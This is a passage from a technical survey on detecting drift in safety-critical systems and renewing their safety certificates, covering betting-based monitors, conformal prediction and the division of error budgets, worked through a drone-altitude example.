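At 1,000 flights a day, the monitor detects a rise to 5% in about four hours and a rise to 2% in under two days. But in the earlier example, where storms became more common, V rose only from 0.5% to 1.2% between summer and autumn. The monitor would need more than a month at the autumn level to detect that rise. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that their method is expected to take longer to detect less harmful changes.

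Detection takes even longer when violations are rare. With a tolerance of 0.1%, detecting a doubling of the violation rate takes about 17,900 flights, and with a tolerance of 0.01% it takes about 179,000, or half a year. In each case, about 35 violations occur before the monitor raises the alarm. If one violation means a lost drone, that is far too many, and the operator needs a monitor that does not wait for violations.

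The delays also assume that she tuned the bet correctly. A bet tuned to 5% loses wealth on average unless V is above 2.5%, so it might never detect a rise to 2%. She can guard against this by putting half of her initial wealth on each bet and tracking the total. She then detects a rise to 2% in about 1,940 flights and a rise to 5% in about 184, roughly 10% later than with the correctly tuned bets.

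### What a long safe period does to the monitor

Suppose V was 0.5% for ten days before it rose to 2%. During those ten days, the value of the bet tuned to 2% typically falls by a factor of about 760 per day. Recovering these losses and reaching 1,000 then takes about 18,700 flights at the higher rate, compared with 1,765 without the losses.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and adapts two standard remedies. The CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor c since any earlier moment, so past losses no longer matter. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth factors since all earlier moments and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c.

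Both give the weaker guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations. With c = 1,000, the operator might have a false alarm every day. If she wants an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, she needs c = 1,000,000. CUSUM then takes up to about 3,530 flights to detect a rise to 2%, which is twice the delay of a fresh betting test but doesn't grow with the length of the safe period.

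Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the average risk since the start of monitoring has exceeded a limit. The limit can be a fixed number, such as the tolerance in a certificate, or the risk measured before deployment plus an allowance. Their betting-based bounds require every outcome to have the same mean, so they use a different bound under drift. In a simulation where the mix of two classes changed after every 200 samples, the test with this bound consistently detected the harmful increase in risk.

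The simple drone test remains valid when V varies, as long as the bet stays fixed and the flights are independent. Suppose the average V since the start has never been above 1%. The expected wealth after any number of flights is the product of the expected factors for those flights. A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the expected wealth is at most 1 and the false-alarm bound still holds. An alarm therefore means, with confidence 1 − a, that the average V since the start has exceeded 1% at some point.

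Because this kind of monitor counts only bad outcomes, it mostly ignores harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on altered images, allowing its error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Of three alterations (blurring the digit, moving it and drawing a zigzag over it), only moving it was consistently harmful, although people can easily read a digit that has moved.

### Watching for any change

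With a conformal test martingale, the operator bets against interchangeability instead of against a violation rate. Each flight gets a score, such as the drone's deviation in metres, and p is the share of scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If the flights are interchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of its earlier values. The operator can therefore bet that p will be unusually high or low, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

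Vovk and colleagues use a simple betting scheme. A bet on high values of p multiplies the wealth by 1 + (p − 0.5), and a bet on low values by 1 − (p − 0.5). The scheme starts with a third of the wealth on each bet and a third in reserve. Before each new observation, it takes 1% from each of these three accounts and shares the total equally among them. This lets the wealth move towards whichever bet starts to win.

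They trained four models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With a threshold of 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the test on a neural network's prediction errors had a median delay of 55 wines. The slowest of the four models had a median delay of 156. These tests used signed errors. Using only the size of the errors raised the delays to between 88 and 720 wines, presumably because the models' errors on red wines tended to go in one direction.

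The fastest test scored each wine by its distance from the nearest training example, without using the wine's quality, and had a median delay of 29. Similarly, a monitor that measures only the wind could warn the drone operator before any violation occurs. But such an alarm does not show that V has increased, since V may be unchanged or even lower.

The test can also lose power when a change lasts. In some of the runs, the wealth stopped growing after several hundred red wines, because new red wines no longer counted as unusual. Slow seasonal drift is similarly hard to detect, because each flight resembles many of the flights just before it.

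The false-alarm guarantee has conditions too. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the decision to stop may use only the sequence of shares, not the raw data. An operator who ends the test because she saw an odd wind record loses the guarantee. *The Premise Is the Problem* studies learners that keep adapting while they produce the scores the monitor uses, which can break interchangeability. The drone operator would face this problem if she retrained the network while monitoring it, because its deviations could change even in steady weather.

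### Monitors that adapt to new conditions

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid alarms about changes that a prediction system can handle. It uses two monitors, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that monitor detects a change, the system trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and uses the result to give more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. The main monitor then ranks each new score among the weighted past scores. It raises an alarm if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, or if the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct.

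The two monitors together can also suggest the cause of a change. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For the drones, the inputs would be the wind and the outcomes the deviations, so an alarm from the main monitor alone would suggest a problem such as worn rotors.

Prinster and colleagues compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, which directly tracks how often prediction intervals miss the outcome. They used three data sets, with 200 runs on each, and a false-alarm probability of 1%. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the conformal monitors raised an alarm after 115 to 192 observations on average, while direct tracking took 475 to 813. When they controlled the average time between false alarms instead, the gap was much smaller,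 with the conformal monitors taking 102 to 157 observations and direct tracking 111 to 193. On bicycle-rental data, the two approaches were equally fast.

The false-alarm guarantee requires that, given the past values, the next observation does not depend on the order in which they arrived. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem, and the correction does not affect their experiments. The guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right, so a harmless change can cause an alarm if the classifier estimates them badly.

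This method can fail to detect that a safety certificate no longer holds. Suppose again that storms become more common and V rises from 0.5% to 1.2%, while the network performs exactly as before in each kind of wind. The weighted monitor adapts to the stormier weather and correctly raises no alarm, because the relation between wind and deviation has not changed. A prediction interval can widen in response, but the drone's three-metre limit is fixed, and the 1% certificate no longer holds. To detect this, the operator would have to use the same weights to recalculate the violation rate from her old tests.

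### Near misses and robot trials

Near misses also relate to safety, and they give evidence earlier than violations do. Suppose 5% of flights stray more than 2.5 metres when V is 1%, and 10% do when V is 2%. A betting test on the 2.5-metre limit then detects the change after about 334 flights instead of 1,765. Its alarm shows only that near misses have become more common, so it is strong evidence about V only if near misses and V rise together.

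Farid and colleagues built a detector for robots on a similar idea. They train a controller with a certified upper limit on its average penalty, run it in new conditions, and test whether the new average is above that limit. In their drone experiments, the penalty falls from 1 to 0 as the drone's closest distance to an obstacle rises from zero to a set threshold. The threshold was 30 cm in the tests with a real drone, so the detector could use near misses as evidence without needing a crash.

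In another experiment, they trained a robot arm to lift mugs and certified a failure rate of at most 10%. When they gave it bowls instead, the detector needed four attempts in simulation and three with the real arm to detect the change. A few attempts can be enough to detect a large change because, if the failure rate were still at most 10%, three failures in a row would have a probability of at most 0.1%.

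The theory assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. Checking after every trial and stopping at the first alarm raises the false-alarm rate, as happened in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation. A betting test would allow checking after every trial without this increase. Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work, along with predicting costs so that the robot doesn't have to fail before an alarm is raised.

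### Testing whether a decision needs to be redone

A decision can remain safe and still be worth replacing. If the operator sets the altitude band in autumn and calm weather returns, the band still contains almost every flight but is wider than necessary. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, test for this kind of change. They split recent data in two, using one half to find a better decision and the other to test whether it improves on the current one by more than a set tolerance. If the planner's priorities are unknown, they first infer those priorities from the planner's original decision.

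One experiment tested the method on a simulated shop that divides its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories. In one scenario, the items within each group changed while demand for each group stayed the same. At the strongest change reported for this comparison, a test for any change in the data raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while the new method raised one in 6%, close to the intended 5%. In another scenario, the best division of space changed but the cost of the current division hardly did. The new method detected this in 68% of runs, compared with 66% for the test for any change and 4% for a monitor that tracked costs.

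Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to the police zones of Atlanta, which were in force from December 2011 to March 2019. With a tolerance of 20%, it raised its first alarm in June 2016. A standard change detector signalled a change at every check. The plan that replaced the old zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a much better plan existed by 2019. But this was a retrospective study of one city, so it cannot show how often such alarms would be right.

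This test can complement a violation monitor for a safety certificate but cannot replace it. Even the best available controller may violate the limit too often in a storm, and the test would give no reason to change that controller.

### Why silence does not renew a certificate

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed ones. A monitor that never bets never raises a false alarm, but its silence is no evidence that the certificate still holds. Even a well-tuned monitor may stay silent for a while after V has risen. With the bet tuned to 2%, the wealth is at least 1,000 after 1,000 flights only if at least 25 of them were violations. If V had been 2% all along, there would be 20 violations on average, so the monitor would often still be silent.

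When Farid and colleagues flew their drone through narrower gaps than in training, ten trials were not enough to reach the 95% confidence they required for an alarm. Their detector can therefore return "unknown", and it classifies conditions as safe only after a separate test for safety. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat the absence of an alarm as inconclusive.

The operator can also bet that V is below 1%. If she stakes all her wealth on each flight, it is multiplied by 1/0.99 after a flight without a violation and drops to zero after a violation. When V is at least 1%, this bet is fair or unfavorable, so her wealth reaches 1/β with probability at most β. This test is equivalent to the zero-violation bound, and for β = 0.0001 it requires 917 flights without a violation.

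With a milder bet, tuned to a V of 0.5%, a violation halves the wealth instead of wiping it out. If V really is 0.5%, this bet takes about 5,950 flights to certify that V is below 1%. Either bet certifies only past flights, so she must still allow for drift up to the next flight.

### When violations are hard to observe

In many systems, a person has to judge whether an outcome was acceptable, and checking every one is impractical. If the drone operator could check only one flight in 20, chosen at random, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 35,300 flights instead of 1,765. Late results are less of a problem because Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can process them in batches when they arrive, but they also delay the alarm.

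Priye and colleagues measured how slow such monitoring can be for a classifier that sorts users' requests. They turned some of its confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, dividing its false-alarm allowance among the checks. When 2.5% of the answers changed in this way, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. They conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the requests already served. A betting test would not need to divide its allowance among the 40 checkpoints, but it would still need to wait for labels.

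A measurement with a known error can replace some direct checks. Suppose the drone's estimate of its deviation is always within 20 cm of the truth. An estimate above 3.2 metres proves a violation, so the operator can raise an alarm if such estimates become more common than ε allows. To renew the certificate, she should count every estimate above 2.8 metres as a violation, as she did to allow for rotor wear. Flights between the two limits count as violations only for renewal, which makes both tests more cautious.

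Without such an error limit, she can train a model to predict violations and check a random sample of its predictions. The predictions for all flights give a first estimate of V, and the average error in the sample corrects it. If the predictions are good, the correction varies little and she needs fewer checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a method of this kind. She has to keep checking during deployment, because a model trained on new rotors may miss the violations caused by worn ones.

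## How should confidence be shared among many successive certificates?

A certificate is not renewed just because the monitor raises no alarm, so the drone operator has to keep issuing new ones. Each has its own chance β of being wrong, and these chances add up over ten years of daily renewals.

### Three promises

The operator could promise any of the following:

- **Separate promise:** each certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − β.
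- **Joint promise:** all the certificates are correct together with probability at least 1 − β.
- **Average promise:** the expected share of wrong certificates is small.

Scenario theorems give a confidence level for each certificate separately, which does not imply the same confidence that all of them are correct. With β = 0.001 and 3,650 daily certificates from separate data, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 1 − 0.999^3650, or 97.4%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the formal difference is whether "for all t" appears inside or outside the probability statement.

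If she issues a certificate every day, the separate promise implies the average one, because expectations add up even when certificates depend on each other. On average, at most 3.65 of the 3,650 certificates are wrong. But the wrong ones may cluster. If each certificate uses the last 5,257 flights, today's shares 81% of its flights with yesterday's, so one lucky week can make several in a row wrong.

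The average promise can fail if she issues certificates only after successful tests. Suppose V is just above the tolerance every day. A test with β = 0.001 still passes about once in 1,000 days, so she would issue three or four certificates in ten years, all of them wrong. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, give a method that limits the expected share of wrong intervals among those a statistician chooses to construct, in a sequence that can continue indefinitely. Related methods for tests regain part of their error budget with each success. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends these methods' guarantee from independent tests to some that depend on their neighbours, which matters when certificates share flights.

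### Dividing β

The union bound gives the joint guarantee. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Two certificates that share flights may fail together, which can make the true probability lower than the sum but never higher.

If the operator knows that she will issue K certificates, she can give each one β/K. For an open-ended deployment, she can give the k-th certificate

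6β/(π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to β however long she continues.

*Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) states a sufficient sample size for convex programs, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). In a worked calculation with d = 10 and ε = 0.05, a single certificate at β = 0.001 needs 677 scenarios. If 3,650 daily certificates share the same β equally, each needs 1,005. The increase is only 48% because β enters through a logarithm, and ten times as many certificates would add just 92 scenarios to each. (The exact binomial sum needs about a third fewer scenarios in both cases.)

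The table compares equal division with two open-ended schedules. Trakas and colleagues use the slower one, in which the k-th share is β/(2.11(k+1)ln²(k+1)).

| Certificate | Equal division over ten years | 6β/(π²k²) | Slower schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,005 | 697 | 705 |
| 10th | 1,005 | 881 | 873 |
| 100th | 1,005 | 1,065 | 1,014 |
| 365th | 1,005 | 1,169 | 1,085 |
| 3,650th | 1,005 | 1,353 | 1,203 |

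The inverse-square schedule is cheaper than equal division for the first 47 certificates and dearer afterwards.

### Correct certificates still allow violations

Sharing β does not reduce ε, so violations still add up over a long deployment. Trakas and colleagues bound the chance that their robot ever leaves its safe region, and this bound grows with every step. In one of their maze settings, they allowed a 30% risk per step and a 20% chance of a wrong certificate. The bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest time a certificate could take effect.

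The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) tunes a controller through repeated trials and uses scenarios to bound the measurement noise in each one. It divides β by the inverse-square schedule, so the noise bounds satisfy the joint promise. But each bound still allows the noise to exceed it with a probability of 10%, and the safety proof assumes that this never happens. Over 200 independent trials, the chance that the noise stays within every bound could be below one in a billion. The safety guarantee may still be true, because it depends only on the combined size of the noise, but the printed proof does not establish it.

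### Why sharing costs more under drift

Tokmak and colleagues draw their scenarios from a noise model, so generating more takes only computing time. For a single measured quantity, their schedule requires 71 scenarios in the first trial and 171 in the 200th.

The drone operator has to take her extra scenarios from further back in the record. The average scenario is 339 steps old in a record of 677 and 503 steps old in a record of 1,005. She therefore has to allow for more drift, which uses up part of the tolerance, so she needs still more scenarios.

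For the fixed neural network, the extra flights may not help. With Δ = 0.000001 and β = 0.001, a clean record of 1,656 flights certifies a V of 0.5%. If 3,650 certificates share that β equally, the drift floor rises from 0.37% to 0.55%, so no clean record, however long, can certify 0.5%. Without drift, about 3,000 clean flights would be enough. Under the inverse-square schedule, the floor rises as the shares shrink, reaching 0.69% at the 3,650th certificate.

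### When a passed test costs nothing

β does not always have to be divided among all the renewals. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied how to approve updates to medical software while limiting the chance of ever approving an unacceptable one. When an update passes its test, their procedures transfer its share of the error budget to later tests.

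Suppose the drone operator tests the network on fresh flights at every renewal, gives each test the full β, and withdraws the network at the first failed test. A certificate is wrong only if V exceeds the tolerance. The first wrong certificate can therefore come only at the first renewal where V is too high, and that test passes with probability at most β. If it fails, she issues no more certificates. The probability that she ever issues a wrong certificate is therefore at most β, however many renewals there are.

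After a failed test, she can start again with a new share of β, so she divides it among failures instead of renewals. The test must not be so strict that good networks often fail it. A clean-record test for V ≤ 1% with β = 0.001 takes about 690 flights, and a network that fails on one flight in 1,000 would fail this test half the time.

The same trick does not work for an altitude band that she designs anew each day. The scenario program returns a band every time, and each new band has its own chance of being too narrow, whatever happened before, so she has to divide β among all the bands.

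### When test results guide the next controller

The union bound requires each certificate to be valid at its own level, but a certificate may not be if the operator retrains the network after seeing how it did on the test flights. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for developers who test successive versions of a model on the same data. If the developers never learn the results, each of H tests can receive β/H. If they learn whether each version passed, they can adapt the next one to the test data. There are at most 2^H sequences of passes and failures, so Renggli and colleagues give each test β/2^H, which covers every version the developers could have produced in response.

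For 32 versions, β = 0.0001 and an error of five percentage points, this takes 6,279 examples instead of about 2,500. Collecting new data for each of the 32 versions would take about 81,000. Under drift, however, a reused test set becomes outdated. If the operator tested one version a day for 32 days on the same flights, the wind distribution could have shifted by 3.2 percentage points in total variation by the end. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that existing methods for controlling errors over a series of updates require identically distributed data over the whole period.

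### Renewal times chosen after seeing the data

The operator might also choose when to renew by looking at the record. Suppose V is 1% and she waits until the last 917 flights are free of violations. Any particular stretch of 917 flights has a probability of only 0.0001 of being clean, but a clean stretch will eventually occur, on average after about a million flights, or a little under three years. A certificate issued then would almost certainly be the result of luck.

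Numbering the certificates does not solve this, because the one she issues is her first. A budget indexed by certificate number works if she decides to renew and fixes the length of the record before collecting it. The decision to renew may depend on anything she has seen by then, including an alarm. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) uses a budget of this kind. Its algorithm tests each new design on a fresh sample, whose size grows with the logarithm of the attempt number, and stops at the first design that passes.

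Alternatively, she can list all the times at which she might stop and divide β among them. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) proves that if a set of bounds holds simultaneously at all the listed times, decisions based on those bounds remain valid even if she uses the data to choose among the times.

A confidence sequence covers every possible stopping time without needing a list of them. It gives one interval after each observation, and with probability at least 1 − β, all the intervals contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this guarantee is equivalent to having a valid interval at any time the analyst picks, by any rule. The paper builds these sequences from the same kind of process as the betting tests.

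For pass-or-fail outcomes, one of their formulas gives the observed failure rate plus or minus

0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/β))/t)

after t flights. For 20,000 flights and β = 0.0001, this is 1.96 percentage points, compared with 1.57 for a Hoeffding interval at a time fixed in advance. The freedom to stop at any time makes the interval about 25% wider.

When V changes, however, the sequence covers the average V since the start, not today's V. After 100 days, the average flight is 50,000 places back, and the operator would have to add five percentage points for drift. She therefore has to start new sequences regularly and give each its own share of β. Trakas and colleagues start a new test at fixed intervals while older ones continue on the same data. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) present a method for deciding which of a language model's answers to release.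 It discards all its evidence at fixed dates, and after each restart it needs about 100 to 400 answers before it can certify anything again.

### Spending error in clinical trials

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before control engineers did. If researchers test the data from a trial of an ineffective treatment at five evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect. An alpha-spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, sets in advance how much of the 5% the trial may use by each stage. A common choice uses very little at first, so that only overwhelming evidence stops the trial early and the final test can still be run at about the 4% level.

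All five tests concern the same treatment effect, and the later ones include the earlier data. Statisticians can therefore calculate the joint error exactly and test at about 1.6% each time, instead of the 1% that equal division would give. The drone operator would gain less from this calculation, because V changes and certificates a week apart share no flights. Her deployment may also have no planned end.

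*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a monitor for runs of fixed length. The monitor can require more evidence for an early alarm, with the threshold falling to its usual level by the end of the run. Unlike in a trial, strict early tests do not allow a more lenient final one, because the threshold never falls below its usual level. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so an operator with many runs should still expect some false alarms.

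### Should a safety case cover the deployment or each period?

Khosravi and Huo argue that the guarantee should cover the whole deployment. They imagine a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures among the first thousand answers breaks the contract, and good results later or at other hospitals do not repair it. The drone operator also has only one deployment, so an average over hypothetical deployments offers little reassurance.

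Frequent updates strengthen the case for controlling error across certificates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that approval rules without error control regularly let the performance of medical software decline over successive updates.

But strict protection can make a system useless. Khosravi and Huo's method never exceeded its limit in 160 deliberately difficult sequences of questions, but in 9 of the 16 settings it released no answers at all. (The abstract nevertheless states that it released answers in every setting.)

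The main argument for a separate promise in each period is that a deployment has no natural length. Under an open-ended schedule, the certificate in year ten needs about twice as many scenarios as the first, although flights in year ten are no more dangerous. A separate promise also limits the average harm. If each certificate holds with probability 1 − β, the expected violation probability in any period is at most ε + β, which is 5.1% in the worked calculation. Dividing β among 3,650 certificates would lower this bound only to just above 5%.

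For the drones, a joint promise for each year would be a sensible compromise. With β = 0.001 a year, each daily certificate needs 913 scenarios, and this number does not grow over the years. The chance of any wrong certificate in ten years is then at most 1%. If one wrong certificate could cause a disaster, the operator should use a joint promise over the whole deployment, even though it needs more scenarios.

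In either case, a drift bound taken from ten earlier autumns has a 9% chance of being too low, and dividing β more finely does not reduce that chance. A bound that is too low could invalidate many certificates at once.

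## What can be promised if the environment may change in any way?

Each of the operator's certificates relied on a limit to how far the wind could drift before the next flight. Suppose she has no such limit. She reserves a band of altitude before each flight, then an imaginary opponent sees the band and chooses the wind. Unless the band covers every altitude the drone could reach, the opponent can push the drone out of it. The violation probability for the next flight may therefore be 1, no matter how many past flights stayed inside the band.

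*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) points out that a predictor for arbitrary data essentially has to include every possible outcome. The only way to avoid this is to choose the prediction at random, which is no use in practice. For example, if the operator reserves the whole sky with probability 95% and nothing otherwise, each flight stays inside its band with probability 95%, whatever the wind.

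The operator can still make a promise about many flights taken together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this kind of long-run guarantee the best one can generally hope for with arbitrary sequences. Scenario-based predictive control also limits an average over time, but only if its scenarios come from the right distribution. Without that condition, the operator has to keep correcting the band as results come in.

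### Correcting the band after every flight

Ordinary conformal prediction would make the band just wide enough to contain 95% of the past deviations from the planned altitude. The method's guarantee depends on how fast the wind changes, even if recent flights get more weight.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this dependence by letting the 5% vary. Let α be the target frequency of violations, and let α_t be the share of past deviations that the band for flight t leaves out. After each flight, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets

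α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the drone left the band and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a violation lowers α_t by 0.0095, which widens the next band. A flight without a violation raises α_t by 0.0005, which narrows the band slightly. The two effects balance when one flight in 20 is a violation. If α_t falls below 0, the band covers every altitude, and if it rises above 1, the band is empty.

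The proof first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once α_t is below 0, the band covers everything, so the next flight cannot be a violation and α_t must rise. Since a single step changes α_t by less than γ, it never gets below −γ. The same argument works at the top, where the band is empty and every flight is a violation. Adding up the updates over T flights then gives

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ(αT − number of violations).

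Because the left side stays within its range, the observed frequency of violations differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

For a target of 5%, a starting value of 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 flights, this is 0.96/100, or 0.96 percentage points.

The limit is tighter on the side that matters for safety. The number of violations can exceed the intended 500 by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is 6, and fall short by at most 96, so the operator will see between 404 and 506. The proof uses no probabilities, so this range holds for every sequence of winds, even if the opponent picks each wind after seeing the band.

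Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and focused on four where a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, ACI's error rate on these stocks stayed within the range expected from independent errors at a 10% rate. The theorem alone allows an error rate of about 50% in such a window, because α_t could be near 1 at the start and near 0 at the end.

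### How little the average may mean

A rule that ignores the wind can meet the same target. The operator reserves the whole sky for each of 19 flights and none of it for the twentieth, then repeats the cycle, so exactly 5% of the flights are violations. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a rule like this as a baseline because it achieves perfect long-run coverage with useless predictions.

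ACI itself can meet its target while the errors bunch together. Suppose the weather grows steadily calmer for 1,900 flights, so that no drone leaves its shrinking band. Over those flights, α_t rises from 0.05 to 1 and the band almost disappears. If a storm then arrives, 106 flights in a row can leave their bands before α_t falls below 0. At 1,000 flights a day, that is about two and a half hours of continuous violations, in the weather when the operator most needs the bands. Over all 2,006 flights, the violation frequency is 5.3%, which the theorem permits.

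*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that the right long-run frequency ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative predictions.

Requiring narrow bands as well makes the problem much harder. Srinivas gives an example with a target of 50%, which can be adapted to drones. In the first half of a deployment, the deviations are around 10 centimetres. In the second half, they are either around 10 metres or around 1 millimetre. A planner who knew the future would cover only the first half if the later deviations were 10 metres, and only the second half if they were 1 millimetre, and would never need a wide band. The operator doesn't know which case she is in. If she covers the first half, her bands may be far wider than necessary, and if she waits, she may have to cover deviations of 10 metres.

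Srinivas proves that any method that keeps its intervals within a constant factor of the best fixed interval's width must, on some sequences, make several times as many errors as the target allows. The multiple grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible widths.

### Guarantees for shorter periods

One remedy is to judge the method over every stretch of time. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, penalise each prediction for being too narrow or too wide. With a 5% target, the penalty is 0.95 for each metre the band falls short and 0.05 for each unnecessary metre. The regret is the total penalty minus the total for the best fixed width. The rule that alternates between covering everything and covering nothing can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of flights,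 so a method with slowly growing regret cannot behave like that.

Bhatnagar and colleagues' algorithm limits the regret over every stretch of k steps to about √k, ignoring constants and logarithms. It starts a new copy of the update at each step, gives each copy a limited lifetime, and combines the copies according to how well they have done so far. The regret allowed per flight shrinks like 1/√k, so the guarantee is still weak for a storm that lasts only a few flights. A regret bound does not in general imply the right frequency of errors, as they also note, so they prove a separate result for the error frequency.

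*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error in coverage over short periods. The method doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance, but the result assumes that the violation probability changes smoothly with the setting α_t, which rules out some of the jumps an opponent could cause.

Another approach requires the right frequency within groups of predictions. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that achieves the target even among predictions that used the same threshold. The alternating rule fails this test because every flight with an empty band is a violation. The user can also name groups in advance, such as all flights with a storm in the forecast. This protects against violations bunching in dangerous weather if the operator can recognise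 that weather before take-off and it occurs often enough.

A method can also set a target for runs of errors. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) counts consecutive errors, resetting the counter to zero after each success. If errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time, the counter would average 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or 1/9. On real data, a method that controlled only the overall frequency of errors had a higher average, which means its errors came in clusters. The paper therefore applied the same kind of update to the counter.

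### Smaller steps in steady weather

ACI never converges, because every result moves α_t. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a version that adjusts the width of the band directly. They prove that with a fixed step, the band will cover nothing infinitely often and everything infinitely often, even if the data are independent and their distribution never changes. For a fixed prediction model, the proof assumes that the target coverage rate is a rational number. If the steps instead shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, the band converges to the right width under the same steady conditions.

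Smaller steps also mean slower correction if conditions change. Suppose the drone's deviations can be up to 10 metres. With a fixed step of 10 centimetres, the violation frequency after 10,000 flights is guaranteed to be within 1.01 percentage points of the target. If the first step is 10 metres and later ones shrink like t^(−0.6), it is only guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points, so for a 5% target the frequency could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest increasing the step again after a suspected shift, and their theorem allows this if the increases are rare enough.

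Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found that the two aims begin to conflict when the limit on violations leaves too little room for chance variation. Even with a perfect 95% band on every flight, the number of violations in 10,000 flights would vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, so it would exceed ACI's limit of 506 more than a third of the time. To stay within that limit, a method must sometimes depart from the band it would choose based on the evidence about the wind.

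Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted excess or shortfall in the number of errors is of order √T or larger, a method can do as well in steady conditions as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Under a tighter limit, every algorithm must do worse than that in steady conditions. Their method achieves the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the number of errors would otherwise leave its permitted range.

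### Planning around moving obstacles

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses ACI to help a simulated drone dodge a frisbee. A predictive controller plans ten steps ahead, 20 times a second. At each step, a simple model forecasts the frisbee's path, and ACI turns the model's recent errors into a safety distance around each forecast position. If the frisbee curves unexpectedly, the errors grow and the controller keeps the drone further away.

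Dixit and colleagues simulated 1,000 throws for each of two targets. With a target of 2.5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which the controller could always find a plan. It also needed less room, with an average closest distance about a fifth of that for an earlier distributionally robust method and just over half of that for a method based on a Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm. But the controller failed to find a plan in 16% of runs, compared with 13% and 3% for the other two methods. They attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the safety distance when the step size is too large.

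Their theorem limits the average violation probability over time, provided that the controller always finds a plan. A throw may be too short for this limit to be useful. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, the theorem allows an expected 11 violations in a five-second throw of 100 control steps, and a single violation is enough for the drone to be hit.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the prediction

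The drone operator can widen a band of altitude, but she cannot widen the three-metre limit on how far a drone may stray from its path. She can only be more careful about when and how the drones fly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust this caution directly. A number λ sets how boldly the controller acts, and after each step it changes to

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t),

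where η is the step size, ε is the target, and the loss can be anything from 0 to 1. The controller thus becomes much more cautious after a serious error and only a little more cautious after a minor one.

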